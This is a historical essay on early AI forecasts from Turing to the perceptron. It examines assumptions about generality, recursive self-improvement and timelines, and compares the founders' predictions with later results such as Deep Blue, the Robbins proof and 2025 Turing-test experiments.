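# Generality, recursive self-improvement and timeline optimism in early AI predictions

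## The three assumptions and where they came from, 1936 to 1956

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. The field got its name in 1955. Between 1950 and the early 1970s, several of its founders predicted a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, expected it to work on its own design, and thought a few decades would be enough to build it. Most of their dates have passed. Forecasters in the 2020s make much the same kind of prediction about what they call artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition, so people on both sides of the current debate keep returning to the old predictions.

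Three assumptions run through those predictions. The first is about generality, the ability of a single system to handle many different tasks, including tasks nobody built it for. The founders expected generality to reach human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. The second is about recursive self-improvement, a loop in which an AI system improves AI design and the improved system does the next round of design better. The third is about the timeline, the forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, and the assumption was that it would arrive soon.

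Any of these assumptions can be true while the others are false. A machine with the abilities of an average office worker in every field would be general, but it couldn't design computers, because the average office worker can't. A program that only tunes its own play at one board game might improve for years without ever being able to read a letter. And someone can believe that both general machines and recursive self-improvement are possible but not expect them until the year 2500.

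A short chain of reasoning connects the assumptions. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that can do all the intellectual work humans do can design machines, including a better version of itself. The better version is also a better designer, so it produces a still better one, and progress after the first such machine is fast. The statistician I. J. Good later turned this reasoning into the best-known argument for an "intelligence explosion".

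This argument has three weak points. "All the work humans do" has to include the work of the best designers, since a machine with typical human ability would not start the self-improvement loop. The loop also depends on how much further progress a given increase in research effort produces. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole endless series fits within two years. If each takes twice as long as the one before, ten redesigns take 1,023 years. Generality alone gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other. Finally, the loop starts only once the general machine exists, so it gives no date for that machine, unless partly capable machines speed up the work of building it.

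### One machine for every task

The confidence about generality came from mathematics. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract machine that works through a table of simple instructions, and showed that a single machine of this kind can do the work of any other once it has the other's table to read. Electronic computers made the idea practical, and *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) explained it to the readers of a philosophy journal. A digital computer has a store, which does the job that paper does for a human clerk. It also has an executive unit for single operations, such as adding two numbers, and a control that makes the machine follow its instructions in the right order. The instructions are stored as numbers alongside the data. Some of them send the control back to an earlier point or make the next step depend on what the store contains,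 so a short list can drive a very long calculation. Changing the machine's job takes only a new list of instructions, so "considerations of speed apart", Turing wrote, there is no need for a new machine for each new computing process.

Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, summarizes the argument that a computer could imitate the brain in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*: a universal machine can do anything computable, so if what the brain does is computable, a computer can imitate it. Turing made the argument himself in a radio talk of May 1951, which the historian Gonçalves (2024) quotes in *Turing’s Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*. Turing argued that if real brains are a sort of machine, then a digital computer with a suitable program will behave like a brain.

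This argument is a strong reply to anyone who holds that machines are in principle incapable of thought. It is much weaker as grounds for a forecast, because it depends on having a suitable program, and a universal machine can imitate only what someone can describe exactly. Turing's own example of a simple machine, a wheel that clicks round through three positions, can be described in a few lines, but nobody had an exact description of a brain.

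The word "general" is also ambiguous. Turing's 1936 theorem concerns the universality of the computer, and a chess program on a universal computer still plays only chess. Human-level machine intelligence needs one program, or one connected set of programs, that can handle all the different tasks, and the theorem does not show how to write it.

Turing's critics in England saw the gap at the time. The physicist and computer pioneer Douglas Hartree had been insisting since 1946 that the machines do only what their operators instruct them to do. In 1949 he supported this with Ada Lovelace's remark of the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued with Turing at a Manchester seminar that October, where he wanted to separate the formal rules of a logical system from the informal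 rules behind our own behaviour. Gonçalves reports that Polanyi later stated the gap precisely, writing that machines can take over any art "to the extent to which the rules of the art can be specified". The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson objected on different grounds, refusing to accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of emotions it had felt, which is a demand for consciousness more than for ability.

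Turing answered the argument from informal behaviour by distinguishing rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, are ones a person can know and follow, while laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body. People lack a complete set of rules of conduct, but it doesn't follow that no laws govern their behaviour, and we could never be sure we had searched enough to conclude that. To illustrate this, he described a small program he had put on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer an untried number.

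So a rule can exist even if no observer can find it. This is a good defence of the view that the brain is a machine. It is also a problem for any plan to program a mind by watching people and writing down the rules they follow, though Turing did not spell this out in his reply.

The theorem also left out speed. *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a BBC radio discussion, used chess to illustrate the problem. The mathematician Max Newman said he could write a routine in an hour or two that would analyse every possible variation of the game and find the best move, if nobody minded its running for thousands of millions of years. Turing agreed that "all the real technical difficulty" lay in the time required. Jack Copeland quotes the exchange in his introduction to Turing's 1950 paper.

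### Turing's forecast and how it turned out

Turing proposed an imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a computer and tries to tell which is which. The game is relevant to generality because the interrogator can raise almost any subject, and so will soon identify a machine that can only discuss chess.

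Turing believed that in about fifty years, programmers could make computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the interrogator could still do clearly better than chance. This forecast is much more modest than one of machines as intelligent as people by 2000.

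Turing based his storage figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He inclined to the low end, guessed that the higher kinds of thinking use only a very small fraction of it, and said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ bits, half of what he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The Manchester machine held about 165,000 bits, roughly one six-thousandth of 10⁹, but he thought 10⁷ was already practicable and did not expect engineering to be the obstacle. He also did not expect to need more speed, since the machine's parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

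That left the programming. Turing reckoned that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty workers might finish the job in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Working every day, they would produce about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, so the estimate is just the size of the store divided by the workers' combined output at Turing's writing speed. It allows no time for mistakes or for finding out what to write, which was the whole of Polanyi's difficulty.

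Turing said that "some more expeditious method seems desurable", and proposed programming a child's mind and educating it instead of programming an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain is something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and so fairly easy to program. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He did not expect experimenters to find a good child machine on the first try. They would teach one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. This would resemble evolution but be faster, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can usually think of a change that might fix it. Experimenters would teach the machine partly through rewards and punishments, but these carry very little information, so it would also need some language in which to take orders.

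This plan matters more than the sixty programmers because it avoids the need for exact description. Turing noted that the teacher of such a machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it. He could not show that the plan worked. He had built one child machine and taught it a few things, but he called his teaching method "too unorthodox for the experiment to be considered really successful".

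Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for the date, and he described two of his analogies as "recitations tending to produce belief". His friend Robin Gandy remembered the paper as propaganda, written quickly and read aloud with giggles. Gonçalves goes further. He reads the fifty years and the 30 per cent of wrong identifications as round numbers that stood for a change in how people would talk about machines, and thinks Turing had no real experiment in mind. That reading seems too neat to me, because Turing also said in the same passage that the only satisfactory support for his view would be to wait for the end of the century and do the experiment.

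Turing's other statements from these years varied widely. In a Manchester lecture of about 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he thought it probable that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, but gave no date for the start. In a letter to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley in the middle of the same year, he doubted that machine thinking would ever start, since people might never have enough storage, or might have it and "just won't find an appropriate programme". In the radio discussion of January 1952, Newman asked about a contest in which no questions were barred, and Turing said a machine would need at least a hundred years to stand a chance. This doesn't contradict his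 fifty-year prediction, because the contest is much harder, but it does mean that 2000 was not his date for human-level machine intelligence.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) treats Turing's 1950 forecast as a timeline prediction of a 30 per cent pass rate by the year 2000, and by that reading it failed. *The Turing Test* (French, 2000) looked back on the "unbridled optimism" of the 1960s and described immense difficulties still ahead. There was still no machine that could pass when the BBC published *Alan Turing* (2012), an essay for the centenary of his birth.

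AI systems passed Turing's threshold in 2025. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, describes an experiment in which interrogators held five-minute typed conversations with a person and an AI system at the same time and then picked the human. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it had been instructed to play a particular human character. They were therefore right in 27 per cent of cases, against Turing's limit of 70. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same instruction, 56 per cent of the time. They picked the older GPT-4o, which was not given the instruction, 21 per cent of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s.

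Turing's date was about twenty-five years too early, and his storage estimate was further off. The Meta model has 405 billion learned numbers, which at sixteen bits each take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, more than six thousand times his figure. He was closer on method, since these systems acquired their abilities by training on huge amounts of text rather than having a team write them out digit by digit, although this training was nothing like a child's education.

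The systems of 2025 met Turing's published forecast, which was only about programming computers to play the game well. Gonçalves, writing before this experiment, argues that Turing wanted a machine that had learned to converse without special preparation for the game, and that nobody has run a real Turing test by this standard. Telling a system to play a human character does look like special preparation. The bigger worry is that five minutes of chat can reveal little about the range of a system's abilities. Turing's hundred-year estimate, which is for the harder contest, runs until 2052.

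### Machines that build better machines

Self-improvement had separate origins. Turing touched on it in 1950, in reply to the claim that a machine can never be the subject of its own thought. He wrote that a machine may help to make up its own programs or predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and that by observing its own results it can modify its programs to serve some purpose better. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". The passage already combines self-improvement with a short timeline, but it does not imply that the improvements would build on each other.

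The same paper contains an analogy that comes closer to a self-improvement loop. In a small atomic pile, an incoming neutron causes a disturbance that dies away, while in a pile above a critical size the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are subcritical, producing on average less than one idea for each idea they are given, and that a few are supercritical and produce whole theories. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too. Hodges reads this as a description of machine intelligence taking off at a critical mass, but the analogy describes ideas leading to more ideas within a mind whose design doesn't change.

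The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann worked on the design problem directly in a 1948 lecture, published in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. (An automaton, here, is any machine that runs by itself.) He started from the puzzle that living things don't get simpler with each generation, although it seems that machines building other machines should. A machine that builds another seems to need the whole plan of its product plus the tools for building it, so it ought to be more complicated than anything it makes.

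Von Neumann avoided this problem by separating the builder from the plan. His design combined a machine that can build whatever a coded description specifies with a device that copies descriptions. If the combination is given a description of itself, it builds a duplicate, complete with a copy of the description. If the description also includes some further machine, it builds something more complex than itself. He concluded that there is a threshold of complexity below which automata can produce only simpler automata, and above which they can reproduce themselves or construct more complex ones. He did not quantify the threshold.

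This refutes the objection that no machine could ever build one superior to itself. But it doesn't supply the kind of loop in Good's argument, because the machine contributes nothing to the description it builds from. The product is more complex because its description is longer, and somebody has to write that description unless chance copying errors happen to improve it. A more complex machine is also not necessarily a more capable one.

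The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby dealt with ability in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). He argued that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting, from many possible answers, one that meets the requirements. Engines multiply the physical power that people put into them, and he reasoned that a device could likewise multiply their power of selection. The designer decides what counts as an acceptable answer, without needing to know the answer himself, and builds a machine that keeps changing its state until it reaches one. A person could therefore build a machine that selects better than he does, which partly answers Lovelace's point.

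This kind of search works only if the designer can state the requirement in a form a machine can check, and if the search ends in a reasonable time. Newman's chess routine meets the first condition but would take thousands of millions of years to finish. Self-improvement did not meet even the first condition in 1956, because the requirement would be something like "a better designer of machines", and nobody could say how a machine should test for that.

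### The Dartmouth proposal

Ashby's paper came out in *Automata Studies*, a collection edited by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the young mathematician John McCarthy. As Gonçalves notes, the editors told American readers that no existing machine could even make a start on Turing's test, and that Turing had speculated that computers would satisfy it "within a few decades". By then Shannon and McCarthy had asked for money for a summer of research at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, together with Marvin Minsky, who had written his thesis on neural nets, and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM.

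*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name and based the project on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can, in principle, be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The argument about the universal computer lacked this premise. Turing proved that a machine can do anything that can be described exactly, and the conjecture adds that all of intelligence can be described this way. Together they imply that human-level machine intelligence is possible. But the proposal presented this premise only as a conjecture, and "in principle" leaves open how long the describing would take. Describing each feature separately also doesn't guarantee a single system that combines them.

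The 1955 Dartmouth proposal lists self-improvement as one of seven topics and gives it three sentences. It says that a truly intelligent machine will probably improve itself, that some schemes for this exist and deserve study, and that it should be possible to study the question in the abstract. It does not claim that self-improvement would speed anything up.

The topic of computers has the most bearing on the timeline. McCarthy and colleagues conceded that the speeds and memories of existing machines might be too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". If they were right, the field was short of ideas, which a few clever people might supply in a summer without waiting for engineers to build better machines.

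*AI prediction case study 1* (Armstrong, 2013) gives the memory of Rochester's own IBM 701 as 73,728 bits, about one fourteen-thousandth of what Turing thought the imitation game needed. Armstrong points out that expecting intelligence from such machines meant assuming that most of the brain's processing goes to waste. That assumption was not obviously false in 1955, but it looks much less plausible now, given how much storage the systems of 2025 needed to hold a five-minute conversation.

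The Dartmouth proposal did anticipate another difficulty. If a machine can check proposed answers to a problem, one method is to try all possible answers in order, but this is too inefficient to use. The proposal called for a theory of how much calculation a problem requires, and reported only partial results towards one.

They thought "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" if ten selected people worked together for two months. They did not say they would solve any of the problems, or promise a thinking machine by any date. Accounts that treat the proposal as a forecast of human-level machine intelligence in a single summer are wrong. Even Armstrong, who called its predictions "very wrong", seems to be judging the authors' hopes for the whole field more than the sentence they wrote.

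His account of why they were hopeful is more useful. They had a record of taking hard problems, building simple models of them and producing working machines. Computers were already doing mathematics that had seemed to need highly skilled humans, and nobody yet had reason to suspect that reading English would be far harder. The researchers reasoned from problems they had solved to problems that looked similar. He adds that a sceptic in 1955 could fairly have replied that formal methods had been applied to the easy problems first.

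Even the modest promise went largely unmet. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and getting $7,500, too late for most people to change their summer plans. Some invitees never came, and almost all the others came for short periods that did not always overlap. "There was no real joint work", he wrote. He called the direct scientific result meagre, though he thought naming the field had mattered a great deal. He and Minsky had theories that summer, but the only results from working programs came from Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play checkers, and from Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, whose program proved theorems in logic.

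## The first problem-solving programs and the ten-year predictions, 1956 to 1960

Newell, Simon and Shaw brought a program called the Logic Theorist to Dartmouth. Newell and Shaw worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that advised the US Air Force, and Simon studied how organizations make decisions at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. They had wanted to write a chess program, but computer memories were too small. They tried geometry and then settled on logic. One reason, according to *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), was that Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from a few logical axioms. Simon worked through the program by hand in December 1955, and RAND's computer produced its first proof on 9 August 1956.

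### How the Logic Theorist found proofs

That first proof was of theorem 2.01, "(p → not-p) → not-p", which means that a statement that implies its own negation is false. The program worked backwards from the theorem, looking for an axiom with a similar shape, and found "(p or p) → p". The rules of logic allow any expression to replace p, as long as it replaces every p, and substituting not-p gives "(not-p or not-p) → not-p". *Principia* defines "a → b" as "not-a or b", so replacing "not-p or not-p" with "p → not-p" gives the theorem.

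Most theorems do not match an axiom so neatly, so the program replaced them with others that would be enough to prove them. To prove B, it could find a known theorem "A → B" and then try to prove A. To prove "A → C", it could take a known "A → B" and try to prove "B → C". Each replacement could lead to several more, most of which did not lead to a proof, so the program used rules of thumb, such as checking whether two expressions looked alike before trying to match them. This is heuristic search, which tries promising steps first but does not guarantee a solution. Trying every possible proof in order of length would find one if it existed, but the Dartmouth proposal had already dismissed that method as too inefficient.

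Newell and his colleagues gave the program the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter, and it proved 38 of them. For theorem 2.85 it found a new and better proof than its programmers had expected, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. These are elementary theorems in the simplest branch of logic, so the claim, repeated on the same page, that the program could prove theorems as well as a talented mathematician is too generous. A systematic procedure designed for this branch also worked better than heuristic search. In 1958 another program used such a procedure, on a faster computer, to prove all of the book's theorems in the branch within minutes.

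Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to learn how it is possible to solve difficult problems at all, as they explained in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), rather than to build the best theorem prover. Simon (1997), in *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, argued that finding a proof is much like finding anything else. Someone looking for a law relating the planets' distances from the sun to the lengths of their years also searches selectively among possibilities. If that is right, a good search method should carry over from logic to other subjects, which would be a start on generality.

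The Logic Theorist itself did not transfer to other kinds of problems, because all its methods were specific to one kind of logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) acknowledged that such a program describes one problem solver in one class of situations, and that someone has to modify it when the situation changes.

### The General Problem Solver

Their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), was an attempt to fix this. It separated the method of solving problems from the description of any particular problem. In the summer of 1957 Newell and Simon studied the record of one person thinking aloud while solving logic problems, and noticed a pattern they called means-ends analysis. They drew the first flowchart of a program based on it in October, and described the program in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958). Laird and Rosenbloom quote Newell's remark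 that GPS was the first program to have "pretensions to generality".

GPS works with states, operators and differences. A state describes the situation at one moment. An operator is an action that turns one state into another, usually only if certain conditions hold. A difference is a way the current state falls short of the goal. The program finds the most important difference, looks up an operator that reduces differences of that kind, and applies it. If the operator's conditions don't hold yet, meeting them becomes a new goal, which the program pursues in the same way.

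The monkey and the bananas is a small puzzle of the kind GPS could solve. A monkey stands at the door of a room. There is a box by the window, and some bananas hang from the ceiling in the centre, too high to reach from the floor. Before the program can start, a person has to supply something like this table:

| Difference | Operator to try | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The monkey's hand is empty | Grab the bananas | The box is in the centre and the monkey is on it |
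| The box is in the wrong place | Push the box | The monkey is on the floor beside the box |
| The monkey is in the wrong place | Walk, or climb the box | The monkey is on the floor; to climb, it must also be beside the box |

The search then runs as follows.

1. The goal is a hand holding bananas, and the hand is empty. The table gives "grab", but its conditions don't hold, so meeting them becomes the new goal.
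2. The box should be in the centre and the monkey should be on it. Both are in the wrong place. The program deals with the box first, because the programmers ranked that as the harder difference. The table gives "push", which needs the monkey beside the box.
3. The monkey is at the door, so the table gives "walk". Nothing prevents this, and the monkey walks to the window.
4. "Push" can now apply. The box and the monkey end up in the centre.
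5. The program returns to the conditions for "grab". The monkey is still on the floor, so the table gives "climb", and the monkey climbs the box.
6. "Grab" applies, and no difference is left.

GPS was general in the sense that the procedure it used for the monkey problem, comparing, looking up and applying, also worked on other problems. Given a different table, it could move rings between pegs or transform expressions in logic.

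People supplied everything else. They decided that only the monkey's place, the box's place and the contents of the hand mattered. They listed the possible actions, matched them to differences and ranked the differences. If they had ranked the monkey's place first, the program would have had the monkey climb the box at the window, then climb down again to push it. They also supplied the hardest part of the solution, the idea that a box can serve as a step, by writing it into the table's conditions for "grab". The puzzle goes back to Wolfgang Köhler's experiments in the 1910s, in which chimpanzees had to realize this for themselves.

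Simon's memoir mentions schemes that let GPS build its own operators from a small set of basic ones, and learn which operators reduced which differences. This moved some of the work from the programmer to the program. But Laird and Rosenbloom say that GPS never directly addressed the choice of what to include in a problem's description, which they call a key insight in solving any problem. Amarel later analysed how different formulations of a single puzzle, in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat, affect the effort a machine needs to solve it, so a person who chooses a good formulation may already have done much of the solving.

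The most thorough test of the program's generality came in a book by George Ernst and Newell, *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969). They tried GPS on eleven kinds of task:

- the monkey and the bananas
- missionaries and cannibals, and a similar river crossing by a father and his sons
- the Tower of Hanoi, which is the puzzle of rings and pegs
- measuring out water with two jugs
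- turning over three coins
- continuing a series of letters
- parsing sentences
- simple integrals
- theorems in a richer kind of logic than the Logic Theorist's
- the bridges of Königsberg, which asks for a walk that crosses each of seven bridges exactly once

The General Problem Solver (GPS) solved ten of the problems it was given. It had no way to prove that a walk crossing each of the Königsberg bridges exactly once is impossible, as Leonhard Euler had done in the eighteenth century.

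This is a real result, because one procedure handled tasks that have little in common on the surface, but it is a narrow one. Each task needed its own hand-written description, and most were short puzzles whose possible moves are easy to list. GPS also tended to generate ever deeper subgoals, and the higher levels of the program could not regain control. People solving the same logic problems moved freely between a rough plan and its details, and even a later version of GPS with a planning stage was less flexible.

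### The address of November 1957

Simon delivered the famous predictions before any of this testing, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, about a month after the first GPS flowchart. (Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions such as how much to produce and when.) The printed version is Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, and the economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces long extracts from it.

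Simon and Newell began by distinguishing well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. A well-structured problem is one that people can state explicitly in numbers and solve by a known and practicable method of computation. They called all other problems ill-structured. In an ill-structured problem, the essential variables may be words, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy. The goal may be vague, as when someone judges the quality of an educational system. Or there may be no practicable method of computation, which they thought was true of most practical problems. Operations research had done well with factory schedules, but executives still made most of their important decisions by judgement and intuition.

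They said this was about to change, because they now had the elements of a theory of heuristic problem solving, and any large, fast computer could be programmed to show intuition, insight and learning. They warned that examples of successful programs were "still very few". The Logic Theorist had the fullest published description. Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen had written a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. One computer designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music that Simon believed was in the manner of Palestrina.

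Nearly all of these programs had a clear goal, such as a valid proof, a won game or a motor that met its specification. Their problems were ill-structured only because they involved symbols or because nobody had a practical method for solving them. None of the programs had to work out what would make an educational system good. The music program came closest, but it followed rules that people had given it, and people judged the result. So the evidence, which was already thin, did not cover problems with vague goals, although Simon and Newell had given vague goals as one of the main reasons for calling a problem ill-structured.

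Pointing to these programs and to how fast the research was moving, they made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would be written as programs for a computer, or at least as qualitative statements about what such programs are like.

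They also made a much larger claim, that there were now machines in the world "that think, that learn, and that create", and that in "a visible future" these machines would be able to handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This is a prediction of human-level machine intelligence, but the ten-year deadline does not apply to it. Simon gave it a date only later, when he allowed twenty years.

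Richard Bellman, the RAND mathematician who invented dynamic programming, objected within months. In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958) he jokingly advised anyone who wanted to be a prophet with honour in his own time and country to follow a "Principle of Optimism: Never make negative predictions". A single success refutes the claim that machines will never do something, but someone who predicts that they soon will can always ask for more time. Simon and Newell had at least given up some of that protection by naming a number of years.

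Bellman also thought it irresponsible to use words like "think", "learn" and "create" of machines without carefully explaining what they meant. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* quotes Simon and Newell's reply that they had given no special explanation because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". That makes the claim clearer but also much harder to defend, because a person who can prove theorems in logic can usually do many other things, and the Logic Theorist could not.

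### Chess as a test of intelligence

Chess came first on the list because Newell had chosen it in 1955 as an especially difficult form of thought. He wanted to use a chess program to learn what kinds of programs were needed for what he called "ultracomplicated problems". No computer could examine every way a game could continue, so he reasoned that a program would have to set goals, judge positions and decide which moves to consider, as people do. In their 1958 paper on chess, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort.

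The reasoning assumes that a machine can play well only by having the abilities that make people play well. If there is another way to play well, winning at chess is little evidence of any other ability. In 1958 the three finished their own chess program, which imitated human players but never played remarkably well.

Samuel's checkers program was better evidence for machine learning. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached using a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces on each side and the freedom to move. Samuel supplied a list of 38 possible features, and the program used 16 at a time. It stored the positions it had met with their scores to avoid recalculating them. If looking ahead from a position gave a different score from its initial one, the program adjusted the weights to bring the two closer together, and it could practise this by playing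 a copy of itself. Samuel reported in 1959 that a program of this kind could learn to beat the person who wrote it in eight or ten hours of play.

Samuel's checkers program answered Lovelace's objection about as well as any program of the period could, since Samuel could not have told it how to play better than he did. But it did little for generality, because it learned how much weight to give to features that Samuel had chosen, and those weights are useless for anything except checkers.

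The deadline for the chess prediction was 1967. That year MIT's Mac Hack, one of the strongest programs of its day, played its first tournaments against people, at the level of an ordinary club player. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997, thirty years after the deadline, but it never became champion because the match was not for the title. According to Conversable Economist, this win took many doublings of computing power.

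Deep Blue won by a method that the argument for chess had left out. It examined about 200 million positions a second on specially built chips and scored them with a formula that chess experts had helped to tune. With about 35 legal moves per position, looking six moves ahead without shortcuts means examining 1.8 billion positions, which takes about nine seconds at that speed. HiTech, an earlier chess machine, shows the change of approach even more clearly. Newell had noticed in the 1950s that only 4,000 to 5,000 different legal moves can ever occur in chess, too many for a computer of that time to store in advance. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, a chance conversation about this twenty years later led to a chip that tested all of them in parallel, a design that was excellent for chess but no use for unrelated tasks such as drafting a sick-leave policy.

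### The other three predictions

The prediction about mathematics is harder to judge, because it depends on what counts as discovering a theorem and what counts as important. The Logic Theorist found a new proof of theorem 2.85, but the theorem was already known. No computer had met the prediction by 1967. The best early candidate is the proof of the Robbins conjecture. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Good mathematicians tried to answer this and failed. In October 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, proved that they are after about eight days of searching.

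Twenty-nine years after the deadline, a machine had found a proof that people had looked for and missed. But a person had thought of the statement, and McCune had chosen the problem and written it in a form the program could use. Specialists cared about the result, but few other mathematicians needed it. The theorem was new and a computer proved it, as predicted, but it is debatable whether the computer "discovered" it and whether it was "important".

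The claims made in 2026 are much larger. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in a release titled *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a result on where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for one special class of objects. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Simon and Newell had remarked in 1957 that a simple algorithm could verify proofs and that finding them was the creative part. Lean does that verification here, but it does not check whether a formal statement captures the problem mathematicians had in mind, or whether the result matters. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and independent mathematicians had had almost no time to examine them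 by 7 October. If even a few of the important results prove correct, the prediction will have been fully met, 59 years late.

The prediction about music has no clear date of fulfillment. In 1957 Simon could cite a competent judge who found the ILLIAC's music aesthetically interesting, but the prediction required critics to accept a computer's music as having considerable value, and they had not done so by 1967. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by the composer David Cope's program for Bach, which showed that a program could imitate an admired style well enough to fool listeners. Critics can argue indefinitely about whether the program had written music of considerable value or had borrowed the value of Bach's.

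The prediction about psychology was more accurate, but it too had failed by 1967. Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked through the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller was sympathetic to the new approach, and found that the Center had run no simulations of thinking as late as 1969. One reason was that its computer needed so much debugging and maintenance, which took up 56 of the 83 hours the Center used it in an average week in 1965 and 1966. Even in Simon's own department, most of the younger psychologists declined to join in.

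The idea that thinking is a kind of computation spread widely in the late 1970s, when psychologists got personal computers. Simon and Newell were therefore right about their field's direction but about ten years too early. Accepting that the mind works like a computer is much easier than writing a theory as a program, however, and "most theories" never took that form. The fourth prediction holds up only because its second half also counts qualitative statements about programs, which can be quite loose.

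Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) counts only the chess prediction as having come true, which seems a little harsh given the Robbins proof. In Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an email exchange, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons.

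He was joking about himself, but he seems to have meant the rest. None of the four predictions came true within ten years, though as a list of things computers would one day do, they look much better now than they did in 1967. The reasons given in the address were a handful of working programs and the speed of recent progress. These were decent grounds for thinking that such things were possible, but they gave almost no information about how long the remaining work would take.

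### The perceptron

The programs in the address depended on people describing the task in detail, except for Selfridge and Dinneen's letter reader and, in part, Samuel's program. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted to avoid this. His perceptron was a network of simplified nerve cells that would learn to tell classes of things apart without precise programming, even if no one understood beforehand what distinguished the classes. This was closer to Turing's plan of educating a machine than to the Dartmouth conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence exactly.

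The statistician I. J. Good explained the perceptron in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). An image falls on a grid of points that are each on or off. Random connections, some exciting and some inhibiting, run from these points to a layer of association units. If x exciting points and y inhibiting points are on, a unit's output is (x − y)v, where v is the unit's value. The association units feed response units, which compete with each other. To train the machine, the experimenter shows it an image and chooses which response unit sends back reinforcement. This raises the value v of association units connected to that response unit. Over many images, the units that react to one class come to favour one response.

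The US Navy, which paid for the work, had shown it to reporters that July. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to be able to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The reporters saw an IBM 704 computer simulate a perceptron, which learned after about fifty attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

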